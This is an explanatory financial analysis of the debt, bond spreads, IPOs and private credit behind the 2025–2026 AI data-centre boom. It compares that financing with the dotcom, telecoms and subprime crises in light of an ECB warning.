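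Amazon cut the price of renting H100 servers by 44% in June 2025, then raised prices for some reserved AI capacity by about 15% in January 2026. The 44% cut, made in one step, is much steeper than the 30% annual decline that causes the loan in the example to fail. The later increase suggests that scarcity can hold prices up even as better chips arrive. All of this evidence comes from years when demand was outrunning supply, so it doesn't show how much a five-year-old chip would earn in a glut.

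### Ratings and credit spreads

Rating agencies consider most hyperscalers very safe borrowers. In February 2026, Moody's rated Microsoft Aaa, its top grade, Alphabet Aa2, Meta Aa3 and Amazon A1, all well within investment grade. Oracle was at Baa2 with a negative outlook, two steps above the "junk" grades that many funds are not allowed to buy. The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* reports similar ratings from S&P, with Microsoft at AAA, Alphabet at AA+ and Oracle at BBB, also with a negative outlook.

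The rating agencies look beyond reported debt. The DESK quotes S&P as saying that it counts obligations that "behave like debt" and judges guarantees case by case. Moody's counts data-centre leases as debt once they begin. But the ratings still depend on revenue forecasts, and *Big tech, big debt*, a post on the ECB's blog (Vaz Cruz et al., 2026), cautioned that these may prove wrong. If they do, investors who rely on the ratings may be accepting too little interest for the risk.

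Hyperscalers' bonds yielded about 0.5 percentage points more than government bonds in September 2025, and that spread had risen to 0.78 points by November, according to Bank of America figures in The Asia Business Daily's *Anxiety Spreads Amid AI Investment Boom... Corporate Bond Credit Risks Sound Alarm*. A year later, the ECB wrote in Box 3 that spreads on hyperscaler bonds had widened compared with those on other corporate bonds, which it read as a possible sign that investors don't fully believe the ratings.

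Much of this concerns Oracle, which the averages don't show. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default, and its yearly price is another measure of risk. The yearly price of insuring Oracle's debt for five years rose from less than 0.5% of the insured amount to roughly 2% by August 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The bond spreads of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta stayed fairly flat, at or below the average for companies rated AA.

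A CDS price gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is. If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, they lose 60%, so:

yearly chance of default ≈ yearly CDS price ÷ 0.6

At a price of 2%, Oracle's implied chance of default is about 3.3% a year, or roughly 15% over five years. Investors' true expectation is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking on risk. Even so, investors were treating Oracle as a much riskier borrower than its investment-grade rating suggested.

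### Doubt or too many bonds?

Spreads can also widen because too many bonds are for sale. A pension fund may like Alphabet's bonds but have a rule against lending more than 2% of its money to one company. Once the fund reaches that limit, Alphabet has to find other buyers and offer them a higher yield, even if nobody thinks the company is more likely to default.

AI-related debt makes up about 15% of the US investment-grade market, according to an estimate in IESE Insight, a business school's magazine. The French bank BNP Paribas expects hyperscalers to sell about $400 billion more in bonds in 2027 and describes a move from "bond scarcity to bond abundance", according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. Lagarde blamed the hyperscalers' bond sales for their higher borrowing costs, but said ECB analysis had found only small and temporary effects on similar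 companies' bonds.

But supply alone doesn't explain which companies' spreads have widened. By Brill's figures, Amazon sold about $99 billion of bonds in 2026 and Alphabet about $80 billion, including those in foreign currencies, while Oracle sold $25 billion. Yet Oracle's spread widened the most. Oracle has much less cash flow than Amazon with which to repay. Its data-centre partners have borrowed heavily too, so investors may already hold more debt that depends on Oracle than its own bond sales suggest. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* attributes the earlier rise in CDS prices both to the volume of bonds and to uncertainty about whether the projects will pay off, and finds that the rise was greatest for hyperscalers with lower ratings.

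*The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt*, from the investment arm of the insurer Allianz, is the most detailed attempt to work out what the spreads should be. It covers eight companies: Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX. Its models build on the work of the economist Robert Merton, in which a company defaults if the value of what it owns falls below what it owes. They estimate how many typical yearly swings in value separate each company from that point.

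Suppose a company's assets are worth $1 trillion, it owes $50 billion, and its value typically moves by 30% a year. In a simple version of the model, the distance to default is:

ln(1,000 ÷ 50) ÷ 0.30 ≈ 10 typical swings

If off-balance-sheet commitments raise the company's debt by 150%, to $125 billion, its distance to default falls to about 7. The company is clearly weaker, but a default within a year is still so unlikely that its bond prices should barely change.

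Allianz found something similar. Counting off-balance-sheet commitments raised the companies' debt by nearly 150% on average. It lowered Microsoft's modelled credit quality from Aaa to A and Meta's from Baa to Ba, which is junk. Yet recognising the leases added only about 0.1 percentage points to the average spread. CDS prices for the group had more than doubled in a year, from about 0.22% to 0.50%. Modelled spreads rose about sixfold once the commitments were included, though from a very low starting point. Allianz concludes that default is still a remote risk but that investors have not fully priced in the commitments. Allianz counts only a little over $1 trillion of them, so using the ECB's larger total would make the companies look weaker still.

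These models estimate a company's value largely from its share price, so a high share price makes its debt look safe. In 2026 those share prices depended on the same expectations about AI that lenders were trying to check. If investors lost faith in AI earnings, the companies' estimated value would fall and their shares would swing more widely. Both changes would reduce the distance to default, while the debt would stay the same or keep growing as new leases began. When Allianz tested a 10% fall in share prices together with larger swings and 50% more debt, the average spread in its models rose by about 0.2 percentage points. That is a small change for Microsoft, and a 10% fall is mild compared with the fall in technology shares after 2000.

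## The comparison with the dotcom bubble

After March 2000, technology shares fell much further than 10%. The Nasdaq Composite, made up largely of such shares, had lost 78% of its value by October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Two connected booms had ended, one in internet shares and one in the telecoms networks that carried internet traffic. The telecoms boom is more relevant to the ECB's warning about debt because companies had borrowed heavily to build those networks.

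### Internet shares and fibre networks, 1995–2002

In the late 1990s, investors bought shares in almost any company connected with the internet. In 1999, 476 companies went public in the US, by the economist Jay Ritter's count, and their shares rose by an average of 71% on their first day of trading. Many had never made a profit. Pets.com, an online pet shop, sold its first shares in February 2000 and announced that November that it was closing. Most of these companies had raised money by selling shares.

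Telecoms companies relied much more on debt. After a 1996 law opened US telephone markets to competition, they spent more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, on fibre-optic cables, switches and wireless networks in about five years. WorldCom, one of the largest, told investors that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. That had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and a colleague found that growth had since slowed to a doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate would multiply traffic nearly 2,000 times and the second only eight times.

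Laying some spare fibre made sense because digging a trench costs far more than the fibre in it. But several companies dug along the same routes, and new equipment let each strand carry many more signals at once. Estimates from around 2001 suggested that less than 5% of US long-distance fibre was in use. Prices collapsed, and companies could not repay their loans. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, soon after admitting to accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history.

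The cables still worked after the companies that laid them went bankrupt. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for a 61.5% stake in the reorganised Global Crossing, and over the following years video streaming and cloud computing came to use much of the fibre.

### Share prices and earnings

Investors often look at a company's price-earnings ratio, which is its share price divided by its yearly earnings per share. At a ratio of 25, a buyer pays $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, which makes sense only if profits grow or the buyer accepts a low return. The table compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, in the two periods. The recent figures are approximate and come from late 2025, a year before the ECB's warning.

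| S&P 500 | Dotcom peak | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to the next year's expected earnings | about 25 | about 23 |
| Price relative to average earnings over the past ten years, after inflation | 44 | about 40 |
| Share of the index in the ten largest companies | about 27% | about 40% |

On both measures of earnings, shares were almost as expensive as in 2000. But some shares in 2000 were far more expensive than the average. Cisco, which made equipment that directs internet traffic, was worth about $555 billion in March 2000, roughly 200 times its yearly profit and 29 times its yearly sales.

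Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, is a natural comparison because investors are again paying for growth. *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Inquisitr, 2026) and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) give different valuations, perhaps because one includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those its convertible notes could convert into. At $1.5 trillion, the company was worth about 18 times its October run-rate revenue, compared with 29 times for Cisco. Anthropic's revenue had also grown about twelvefold in a year, while Cisco's grew by just over half.

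If Anthropic's shareholders want a return of 9% a year for five years, the company would have to be worth about $2.3 trillion in 2031. If investors then paid 25 times earnings, it would need $92 billion in profit, or about $370 billion in revenue if it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit. Revenue would have to grow to 4.6 times the October rate. On the same assumptions, Cisco's profit needed to grow almost 13-fold between 2000 and 2005, but it only doubled. Anthropic's price therefore looks less extreme than Cisco's did, though Cisco started with a solid profit.

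Price-earnings ratios also depend on what companies count as earnings. More than two thirds of Alphabet's second-quarter earnings came from revaluing its stakes in other companies. At an illustrative share price of $300, Alphabet's shares would trade at about 8 times annualised earnings with those gains and 26 times without them. High valuations of AI companies can make shares in the companies that own stakes in them look cheap.

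### Concentration in a few companies

In late 2025, about $4,000 of every $10,000 invested in an S&P 500 fund was in the index's ten largest companies, compared with $2,700 in 2000. If the shares of the ten largest companies halved and the rest held steady, the fund would lose about 20%, compared with 13.5% in 2000.

The largest companies in the index also have more in common than they did in 2000. The top ten then included General Electric, Exxon Mobil and Walmart, whose sales had little to do with the internet. In late 2025 nearly all of the top ten were technology companies, and several sold to each other. If Microsoft and Meta bought fewer chips, Nvidia and Broadcom would lose revenue, so one piece of news could lower the share prices of companies that make up a large part of the index.

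Concentration is less worrying when profits are concentrated too. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter, more than 20 times what Cisco earned in its whole 2000 financial year, so it is unsurprising that it makes up a large part of the market. Profits on that scale may justify the share prices, but people saving through a fund would still lose money if those profits fell.

### The share listings of 2026

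Companies sold a record $251 billion of shares in the US between 1 January and 26 June 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in *SpaceX领衔，美国上半年股票发售额达2510亿美元，创历史新高* (杨, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, and Alphabet accounted for more than two thirds of the total. Alphabet's $85 billion sale was not an IPO, since investors could already trade its shares. The table lists the year's main AI-related listings.

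| Company | Listed in | Money raised | Share price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, a chip designer | May | $6.4bn | Near the offer price within about a month |
| SpaceX | June | $75bn, or $86.2bn by a wider count | Back at the offer price by mid-July |
| SK Hynix, a memory chipmaker | July | over $26bn | |
| Anthropic | November | $81.3bn | Up 17% on the first day |

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the lower figure for SpaceX, $75 billion, and 杨 gives the higher one. The two figures are consistent if the banks used a common option to sell 15% more shares when demand is strong, since $75 billion plus 15% is about $86.2 billion. Even the lower figure is more than all US IPOs had raised in the previous two years combined, according to EMARKETER's *IPOs test investor appetite for unprofitable AI giants* (2026).

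Vujčić compared the surge with the dotcom record relative to the size of the US economy. IPOs raised about $65 billion in each of 1999 and 2000 by Ritter's count, or 0.6–0.7% of US output. The four listings in the table raised about $200 billion, including SpaceX's extra shares, or about 0.6% of US output of roughly $32 trillion. Nine other US companies had raised more than $1 billion each by late June. The total was therefore close to the old record before counting smaller listings, which fits Vujčić's warning. However, some counts would exclude SK Hynix because its shares already traded in Seoul.

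Such surges "have often coincided with market peaks", Vujčić said in the speech that Morningstar reported. A plausible reason is that a company's owners prefer to sell when prices are high, because they get more money for the same stake. The last surge was in 2021, and 金融界 points out that the Nasdaq fell by a third the following year, though the Fed was also raising interest rates quickly. But surges are a poor guide to when prices will peak. More companies went public in 1996 than in 1999, and share prices kept rising for over three years after that 1996 surge.

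Companies may also be listing later and at a larger size because they can raise so much money privately, as Marketplace's *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?* (2026) suggests. SpaceX fits this explanation, since it was 24 years old when it went public. Anthropic was only about five, a typical age for a company listing in 1999, but it had already raised $141 billion. The large listings in 2026 are therefore partly a backlog of companies that would have gone public at a much smaller size in the 1990s.

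Investors also reacted more calmly than in 1999. Anthropic's shares gained 17% on their first day, compared with an average of 71% in 1999, and US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day, as Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Earlier in the summer, SpaceX had lost more than $1 trillion of market value from its peak. Investors seem to have been disputing prices more than buying at any price.

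The listings affect lenders differently from shareholders. Anthropic never has to repay the $81.3 billion it raised, which is more than it owes its suppliers for the year from October 2026, so those suppliers are more likely to be paid. But a listing can also lead to more borrowing. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds less than two weeks after its IPO, and 金融界 reported in July that the bonds' price had dropped sharply.

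### Why index funds buy the new giants

The third special feature in the ECB's Review, *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026), links the listings to passive investing. A passive fund, or index fund, copies a list of shares (the index) instead of choosing among them. If a company makes up 3% of the index, the fund puts about 3% of its money into that company. When a very large newly listed company joins the index, every fund that copies the index has to buy the shares, whatever its managers think of the price. The fund usually sells a little of each of its other holdings to pay for them.

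Index funds were a small part of the market in 2000, but by the mid-2020s they held more than half of the money in US share funds. Even in December 1999, Yahoo's shares rose by about 64% in the week between the announcement that it would join the S&P 500 and its entry, as traders bought shares they knew index funds would soon need. The shares later lost more than 90% of their value.

The S&P 500 traditionally required a year of trading and a record of profits before a company could join, which would have kept a loss-making company out for a long time. Other indexes let companies in sooner. According to 金融界, SpaceX was already in many index funds by mid-July 2026, about a month after its listing, because of rule changes.

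The other important rule is whether an index counts all of a company's shares or only the free float, the shares outsiders can trade. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, between 5% and 8% of the company. Suppose funds with $10 trillion copy a $50 trillion index, and a company worth $1.5 trillion joins it with a free float of 6%, or $90 billion.

- If the index counts only the free float, the funds must buy about $18 billion of shares, a fifth of those available.
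- If it counts the whole company, they need about $290 billion, more than three times what is for sale.

For this reason, index providers generally weight companies by free float or limit the weight of those with few tradable shares. But employees and early investors can usually sell some months after a listing. If their sales raise the free float to 30%, the funds in the example have to buy another $71 billion of shares, at a price originally set by trading in a small number of shares. The early investors get a ready buyer, and ordinary savers take on part of their risk.

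Savers can also buy shares directly. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for individual investors. The full 20% would be worth about $16 billion. The ECB warned that listings near a market peak can shift significant risks to less experienced investors, according to *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* (Kitson, 2026). Index funds also expose people who never decided to buy Anthropic to these risks, though diversification limits how much they can lose on any one company.

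### How investors can lose on a technology that works

According to CFi.CN, the ECB warned that even if AI transforms the economy, a credit-driven boom could well lead to overcapacity, misallocated capital and credit losses. This is possible because total investment can be too large even when each company's decision is reasonable.

Suppose the market will need 100 data centres. Five companies each expect to win 30% of it, so together they build 150. Each data centre costs $20 million a year to run and has $80 million in annual loan payments, so its owner needs $100 million a year in rent. But with 50 empty, an owner is better off accepting any rent above $20 million than having no tenant. If competition pushes the rent down to $50 million, the owner has only $30 million left for the loan payments and defaults.

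The lender now sells the data centre for a quarter of what it cost. The new owner has loan payments of $20 million a year and makes a yearly profit of $10 million at the same rent that ruined the first owner. Customers pay half as much as they would have and may use AI for things that were too expensive before, so the first investors' overpayment helps the technology succeed.

Fibre followed this pattern closely. Demand for the internet kept growing throughout the crash, but bandwidth prices fell too far for the first owners to repay their loans. Less was wasted than the lenders lost, because later owners and their customers got cheap capacity. Leaving the fibre unused for years was still wasteful, because the same money could have built something people needed in 2001.

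Shareholders can lose money even if the company survives. Cisco's yearly sales roughly tripled between 2000 and 2025, but its share price did not pass its March 2000 peak until December 2025. Someone who bought at that peak was right about the internet and Cisco's future importance, but earned little besides dividends for 25 years.

The comparison with fibre understates the risk to AI investors, because a chip left idle for six years loses most of its value, while an unused cable is still useful. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, so the buyer of a bankrupt data centre would still get something valuable, but would probably need to fill it with new chips. However, a glut of chips should end sooner than a glut of fibre. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, a fifth of the capacity disappears every year that nobody buys more. The shrinking supply would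 help the surviving owners, but the lack of new orders would badly hurt Nvidia.

### Profits and full data centres

The main objection to the comparison is that the companies leading the AI boom are highly profitable and can rent out nearly all their computing power, and that six-year-old AI chips still have paying users. Global Crossing, by contrast, had already sold its profitable local telephone business when it went bankrupt, and most of its industry's fibre was unused.

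This argument is strong for the hyperscalers' debt, which they could repay from their older businesses, but weaker for their share prices. Microsoft was also very profitable in 2000, and its shares took more than 16 years to regain their 1999 peak.

Full data centres are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show only that companies built the right amount a few years ago. Those still under construction will fill up only if demand is strong enough in 2028 or 2029. The telecoms companies' worst mistake was assuming that the growth of 1995 and 1996, which was real, would continue. Anthropic's twelvefold growth is also real, and it is almost exactly what doubling every 100 days would produce over a year. The companies signing leases don't need growth to continue at that rate, but they need it to slow gradually.

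The labs and developers are in a weaker position than the hyperscalers. EMARKETER describes SpaceX's IPO as a test of whether investors will keep funding AI companies that burn billions in the hope of distant profits. Developers own little besides data centres and owe debt on them, much as many fibre companies did with their networks. If the tenant is a lab, or a hyperscaler that can leave after four years, the developer's lenders are relying on future demand for AI, as Global Crossing's lenders relied on future internet traffic.

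## The comparison with the subprime bubble

When WorldCom, Global Crossing and other telecoms companies went bankrupt, their lenders lost tens of billions of dollars, but no large US bank failed. Five years later, losses on US mortgages set off a banking crisis. Subprime mortgages totalled about $1.5 trillion in 2006, so even if all of them had become worthless, lenders would have lost less than a third of the roughly $5 trillion that owners of Nasdaq shares lost after March 2000. The mortgage losses did more damage because banks and their investment vehicles had bought the loans with borrowed money, much of which they had to repay within days or months.

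### How mortgage losses became a banking crisis

On a typical subprime mortgage, the interest rate was low for two years and then jumped, and the borrower hoped to refinance before that happened. This worked while house prices rose. After prices peaked in 2006, new loans became hard to get, and many borrowers couldn't afford the higher payments.

The company that made the loan usually sold it to a bank, which pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors securities in senior and junior layers. Some data-centre owners now sell similar securities backed by leases. Rating agencies gave most of each mortgage pool their top grade, AAA. The lower layers were harder to sell, so banks bought them, pooled them again and divided the new pool into layers too. These new securities were called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and the agencies rated most of them AAA as well.

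Suppose a lower layer absorbs losses between 5% and 10% of a mortgage pool. A bank collects such layers from 100 similar pools and sells a CDO backed by them. The CDO's senior layer makes up 75% of the total and loses money only after losses have wiped out the other 25%.

| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the lower layers | Loss on the CDO's senior layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 6% | 20% | 0% |
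| 8% | 60% | 47% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

The senior layer is very safe if a few of the 100 pools go bad, as in a local slump. If they all go bad together, the layer can move from no loss to total loss while mortgage losses rise by only four percentage points. House prices fell across the country, which the rating models had treated as very unlikely. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), the official US inquiry, Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and 83% of that year's AAA securities later lost the rating.

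Banks also set up vehicles outside their balance sheets to hold long-term securities of this and other kinds. The vehicles paid for them mainly by selling commercial paper, which is debt repaid within a few months at most. A vehicle with $10 billion of assets might have raised $800 million from its own long-term investors and $9.2 billion from commercial paper. If the paper ran for 90 days, the vehicle had to find lenders for about $100 million every day. The vehicles made money because they paid slightly less interest on their short-term debt than their securities earned.

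On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value their US mortgage securities. Buyers of commercial paper couldn't tell which of the vehicles issuing it held bad mortgages, and they gave up little by avoiding them all. They waited for their loans to fall due and put the money somewhere safer. The ECB lent banks about €95 billion that day to keep them in cash. By the end of the year, the amount of commercial paper issued by these vehicles had shrunk by about a third.

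This was a run, which can ruin a vehicle even if its assets are sound. If the vehicle in the example has to sell all its assets quickly at 10% below their real value, it raises $9 billion and can't repay the $9.2 billion it owes, even if every mortgage borrower would eventually have paid. Its sales also push down the price of similar securities, which puts other vehicles that hold them in trouble.

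### Citigroup's $49 billion

Citigroup, then one of the world's largest banks, sponsored seven structured investment vehicles of this type. They held few subprime mortgages, but their lenders withdrew anyway, and between August and December 2007 their assets fell from $87 billion to $49 billion. Citigroup then said it would take the remaining $49 billion onto its own balance sheet. It wanted to prevent rating downgrades and fire sales, as Lichtenberg recounts.

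No contract obliged Citigroup to take over all those assets. But if it had let the vehicles fail, investors might have stopped lending to anything connected with Citigroup. The bank could absorb only small unexpected losses, because its equity was only about 5% of its assets.

Citigroup had also promised to buy the commercial paper of certain CDOs if other investors stopped buying it, and this promise cost it more. It had set aside almost no capital for this, and in 2007 it ended up with $25 billion of paper that depended on mortgages. The following year, the US government put $45 billion into the bank. By then Lehman Brothers had failed and the run had spread to other investment banks and to money-market funds, where people and companies keep spare cash.

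### The likenesses in Box 3

The ECB itself named the subprime bubble, and Lichtenberg also credits Box 3 with listing five features of AI financing that resemble 2008: obligations that companies don't record as debt, revenue that suppliers fund themselves, credit ratings that bond investors may not believe, loans that outlast the assets they paid for, and leverage building up outside banks. The specific events from 2007 and 2008 seem to be his additions. He compared the hyperscalers' leases to Citigroup's vehicles, and he quoted the FCIC on ratings and on a "lack of transparency". The ECB's claim that the shift into debt "invokes historical parallels" is much weaker than a claim that Meta's leases are like Citigroup's vehicles.

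The two periods are most alike in their unrecorded obligations. In both, a strong company's support lets a separate vehicle borrow more cheaply, while the company's balance sheet shows little of the risk. The timing is very different, however. Citigroup had to find money within months because the vehicles' lenders could withdraw their funding. A hyperscaler that no longer needs a data centre owes rent year by year, which is why the ECB expects the debt to reach balance sheets "gradually". The hyperscalers can also bear larger losses. Meta's guarantee on its Hyperion data centre could cost it at most $28 billion, less than its operations generated in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

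**Self-funded revenue** has a closer precedent in Lucent's loans to telecoms companies than in subprime lending. Lichtenberg compares it only to the FCIC's general complaint about transparency. But in the mortgage boom, banks also created much of the demand for securities that other investors didn't want, because by 2006 CDOs were buying most of the riskier mortgage layers. When investors stopped buying CDOs, that demand disappeared almost at once. Demand from AI labs should be more stable because labs also have paying customers, but orders that depend on a supplier's money could disappear in the same way.

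The comparison with subprime ratings is weak for the hyperscalers' own bonds. The FCIC called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" because investors had relied on AAA ratings to buy loans they would otherwise have avoided. Investors can judge Microsoft from its published accounts, and it would almost certainly repay even if Moody's cut its rating by several grades. Investors also seem less trusting than in 2006, when they accepted very little extra yield on AAA mortgage securities. The wider spreads on hyperscaler bonds suggest that prices already reflect some of their doubts. Ratings matter more for data-centre vehicles and pools of leases, whose buyers have to trust assumptions about tenants and resale values.

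In 2008, the dangerous mismatch was that 90-day loans were paying for assets that lasted decades. Loans that outlasted their assets were not the problem, since a house normally outlasts a 30-year mortgage. Both then and now, a borrower can owe more than the collateral is worth, as nearly a quarter of US homeowners with mortgages did at the end of 2009. This is more predictable with chips, so a careful lender can plan for it, but an obsolete chip won't recover its price as a house can after a slump.

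The comparison depends most on leverage outside banks, because such leverage can turn an ordinary loss into forced sales. Whether it does depends on how much the lenders have themselves borrowed, and for how long.

### Can AI debt suffer a run?

A run can happen only if lenders can get their money back soon and the borrower cannot repay them without selling assets at a loss. AI debt looks different from the mortgage vehicles' debt in both respects.

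| | Mortgage vehicles in 2007 | AI debt in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When lenders can leave | Within days or months | Mostly after years |
| Collateral | Securities that depended on house prices | Leases, buildings and chips, or a large company's whole business |
| Typical lenders | Money-market funds and other investors with spare cash | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds, private credit funds and banks |
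| Insurance and repackaging | Widespread | Large guarantees from technology companies, and some securities backed by leases |

**Maturity.** A borrower with $10 billion of 90-day loans has to renew about $110 million a day. If it has five-year loans that fall due evenly, it has to renew only about $5.5 million a day, so it could survive months of a panic that would bankrupt the first borrower within weeks. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049. Holders who get nervous can sell them, which lowers the price, but they can't demand early repayment for that reason alone.

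Slok (2026), in a paper for the ECB's annual forum, argues that the AI boom is more stable than earlier ones because much of the money comes from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which don't have to pay it back at short notice. In Slok's example, a data centre that lasts 20 years suits a pension fund that plans 20 years ahead better than a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. Torsten Slok is the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm that does this kind of lending and owns a life insurer, so he has an interest in the conclusion. His reasoning is still sound, at least for buildings, but it is less reassuring for chips, because a long-term lender can still lose money on equipment that nobody wants after five years.

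Long-term loans don't protect a borrower that needs new money. A developer with a half-built data centre may be able to pay its existing lenders and still fail if nobody will finance the rest of the construction. Hyperscalers could respond by building less, but smaller companies that have already signed construction contracts and ordered chips have fewer options. A funding shortage of this kind would develop more slowly than a run and would harm new projects most, but it could affect several developers in the same year if lenders lost confidence in AI.

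In 2008, many financial firms borrowed overnight against securities. When the prices of those securities fell, lenders demanded more collateral or cash the next morning, so a firm could run out of money before anyone had defaulted. A normal term loan for chips or a building has a fixed repayment schedule. The lender may be able to demand early repayment if the borrower breaches the loan's conditions, but a drop in chip prices doesn't usually force the borrower to find cash overnight. The collateral is arguably worse than a house, because it has fewer possible buyers, and by the time a lender had to sell, they would all have lost interest for the same reason.

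According to EconoTimes' account of the Fed's report, the riskier debt and shares in AI financing structures are held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (US funds that lend to businesses) and other private-debt vehicles. Life insurers are not very vulnerable to runs, because most customers lose money if they cancel a policy early. But some of the funds let investors withdraw, so a fund that lent to a data centre could face a run.

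Money-market funds bought a lot of commercial paper before 2007 but now look less likely to do so. According to Yicai, the Fed found that the funds had kept growing, but that most of the growth was in funds that buy government debt, which have historically been the least prone to runs. The Fed rated funding risk across the US financial system as moderate.

**Insurance.** The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on nearly $80 billion of CDOs. Its contracts required it to hand over cash when the CDOs' prices or its own credit rating fell, and in September 2008 it ran out of cash. The US government eventually committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion in Ohio is larger than AIG's promise, and like AIG's it would be most needed when the guarantor was in trouble. But Nvidia has to pay when a tenant misses its payments, not when the market price of a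 data centre drops. It would therefore have years to meet most of the cost, out of larger profits than AIG ever had.

Banks also buy protection on their loans. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps a pool of loans on its books and pays an investor, often a private credit fund, to absorb part of any losses. If the fund borrowed from another bank to do the deal, some of the risk returns to the banking system. The ECB left these transfers out of its May 2026 estimate of exposure to private credit.

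Securities backed by data-centre leases are also sold in layers, but a single round of layering is fairly easy to analyse. Most of the damage in the CDO example came from the second round, which turned the weak layers of many pools into securities rated AAA. AI debt had not visibly reached that stage by late 2026, but it was moving away from plain corporate bonds. According to Yicai, the Fed's report describes a mix that now includes private debt, structured credit (pooled loans sold in layers) and project finance.

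### Private credit against subprime

The ECB had already compared private credit with subprime lending in a special feature of its May 2026 Review. The US private credit market was about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, almost as large in dollars as subprime lending in 2006, but the US economy had more than doubled in the meantime.

| | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Subprime mortgages, 2006 | $1.5 trillion | 10.9% |
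| US private credit, end of 2024 | $1.4 trillion | 4.7% |

Relative to the economy, subprime lending was therefore about 2.3 times as large. Most private credit was unrelated to data centres. It typically goes to medium-sized companies without a credit rating, and often pays for private equity firms to buy them. Lenders are also exposed to AI through the software industry, a large borrower, because better models could ruin some software companies.

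A closer measure of AI borrowing is the Fed's estimate, reported by EconoTimes, that outstanding public debt for AI infrastructure exceeds $1.1 trillion. That is about 3.4% of US output in 2026. The estimate leaves out private deals but includes bonds from some of the world's safest companies, so it isn't equivalent to the subprime total.

The ECB also pointed out that "leverage in private credit is low" and that most of the funding is long-term and "not subject to run risk". It cited estimates of average leverage of about 40% at euro area private debt funds and 30% at US ones. If the owner of a $100 million data centre borrows $80 million from a private credit fund, then on a cautious reading of the 40% figure, the fund has borrowed $32 million of that from a bank and raised $48 million from investors.

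If the owner defaults and the data centre sells for $50 million, the owner loses its $20 million and the fund's investors lose $30 million. The bank gets all its money back, and would lose money only if the sale raised less than $32 million. By contrast, the vehicle in the commercial paper example couldn't repay its lenders after a fall of 10%.

The ECB also warns that in this kind of chain, a fund's borrowing comes on top of what the company below it and the investor above it have borrowed. If an insurer provided the fund's $48 million, and only a tenth of that was the insurer's own capital, then about $25 million, not $68 million, could be lost without harming a lender or policyholder. Insurers spread their money over many investments, so a single bad data centre would hardly matter to them, but a fall in the value of most AI debt at once might.

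Private credit funds also had a reserve of money that investors had promised but the funds had not yet lent. In September 2025, institutional funds worldwide had about €508 billion in reserve, compared with about €1.1 trillion already invested. In August 2007, by contrast, investment vehicles needed new funding every day. But the ECB thinks the reserve could tempt fund managers to make bad loans just to use the money.

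### How strong is the case against the comparison?

There is a good argument that the ECB was wrong to mention subprime. Many subprime borrowers could repay only by refinancing, while the biggest AI borrowers are among the most profitable companies in history. Most of the money they have borrowed is committed for years. Direct losses at euro area banks would probably also be small. The ECB put these banks' exposure to private credit at €62.5 billion, or 2.5% of their equity, and wrote that their exposure to US subprime had been much larger. In its severe scenario for private credit, losses were at most 1.3% of the banks' equity, partly because banks are usually repaid first.

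*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, also described the risks to financial stability as "moderate". But it came out in January, before most of the year's borrowing, and predicted that private credit's role would grow fast. The ECB's figure for banks is similarly limited, since it covers 12 banks, uses data from 2024 and leaves out money that funds can still draw from them. The exposure is also concentrated, so one or two banks may have a lot to lose despite a low average.

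The claim that banks have little exposure is harder to defend in the US, where the largest banks' exposure is close to $1 trillion on the Fed's broad definition. Much of that is to large technology companies and utilities that are unlikely to default. If 10% of the total went bad and the banks lost half of that amount, they would lose about $50 billion, less than JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, earned in 2024. Direct losses therefore look bearable in the US too, though banks could lose more if trouble in AI also hurt their other borrowers.

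On present evidence, AI financing resembles the subprime bubble in its hidden obligations but mostly not in its exposure to runs. The hidden obligations deserve some weight because uncertainty about who held the losses helped start the run of 2007, and the Fed's Barr has warned of the same opacity in AI financing. The ECB cites the defaults of First Brands, which made car parts, and Tricolor, a subprime car lender, as examples of how opacity and weak lending standards can spread losses in private credit. Fraud may also have played a part in both defaults.

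The case against the comparison would weaken if private credit filled the funding gap that the ECB describes. The ECB cites a market estimate that data centres will need $3 trillion over the next few years, and that up to 30% of this, or about $900 billion, could come from private credit. If US lenders provided all of that and nothing else changed, the US private credit market would grow from $1.4 trillion to $2.3 trillion, or roughly 7% of 2026 US output. The lenders would also be less diversified, since a large part of their loans would depend on one industry.

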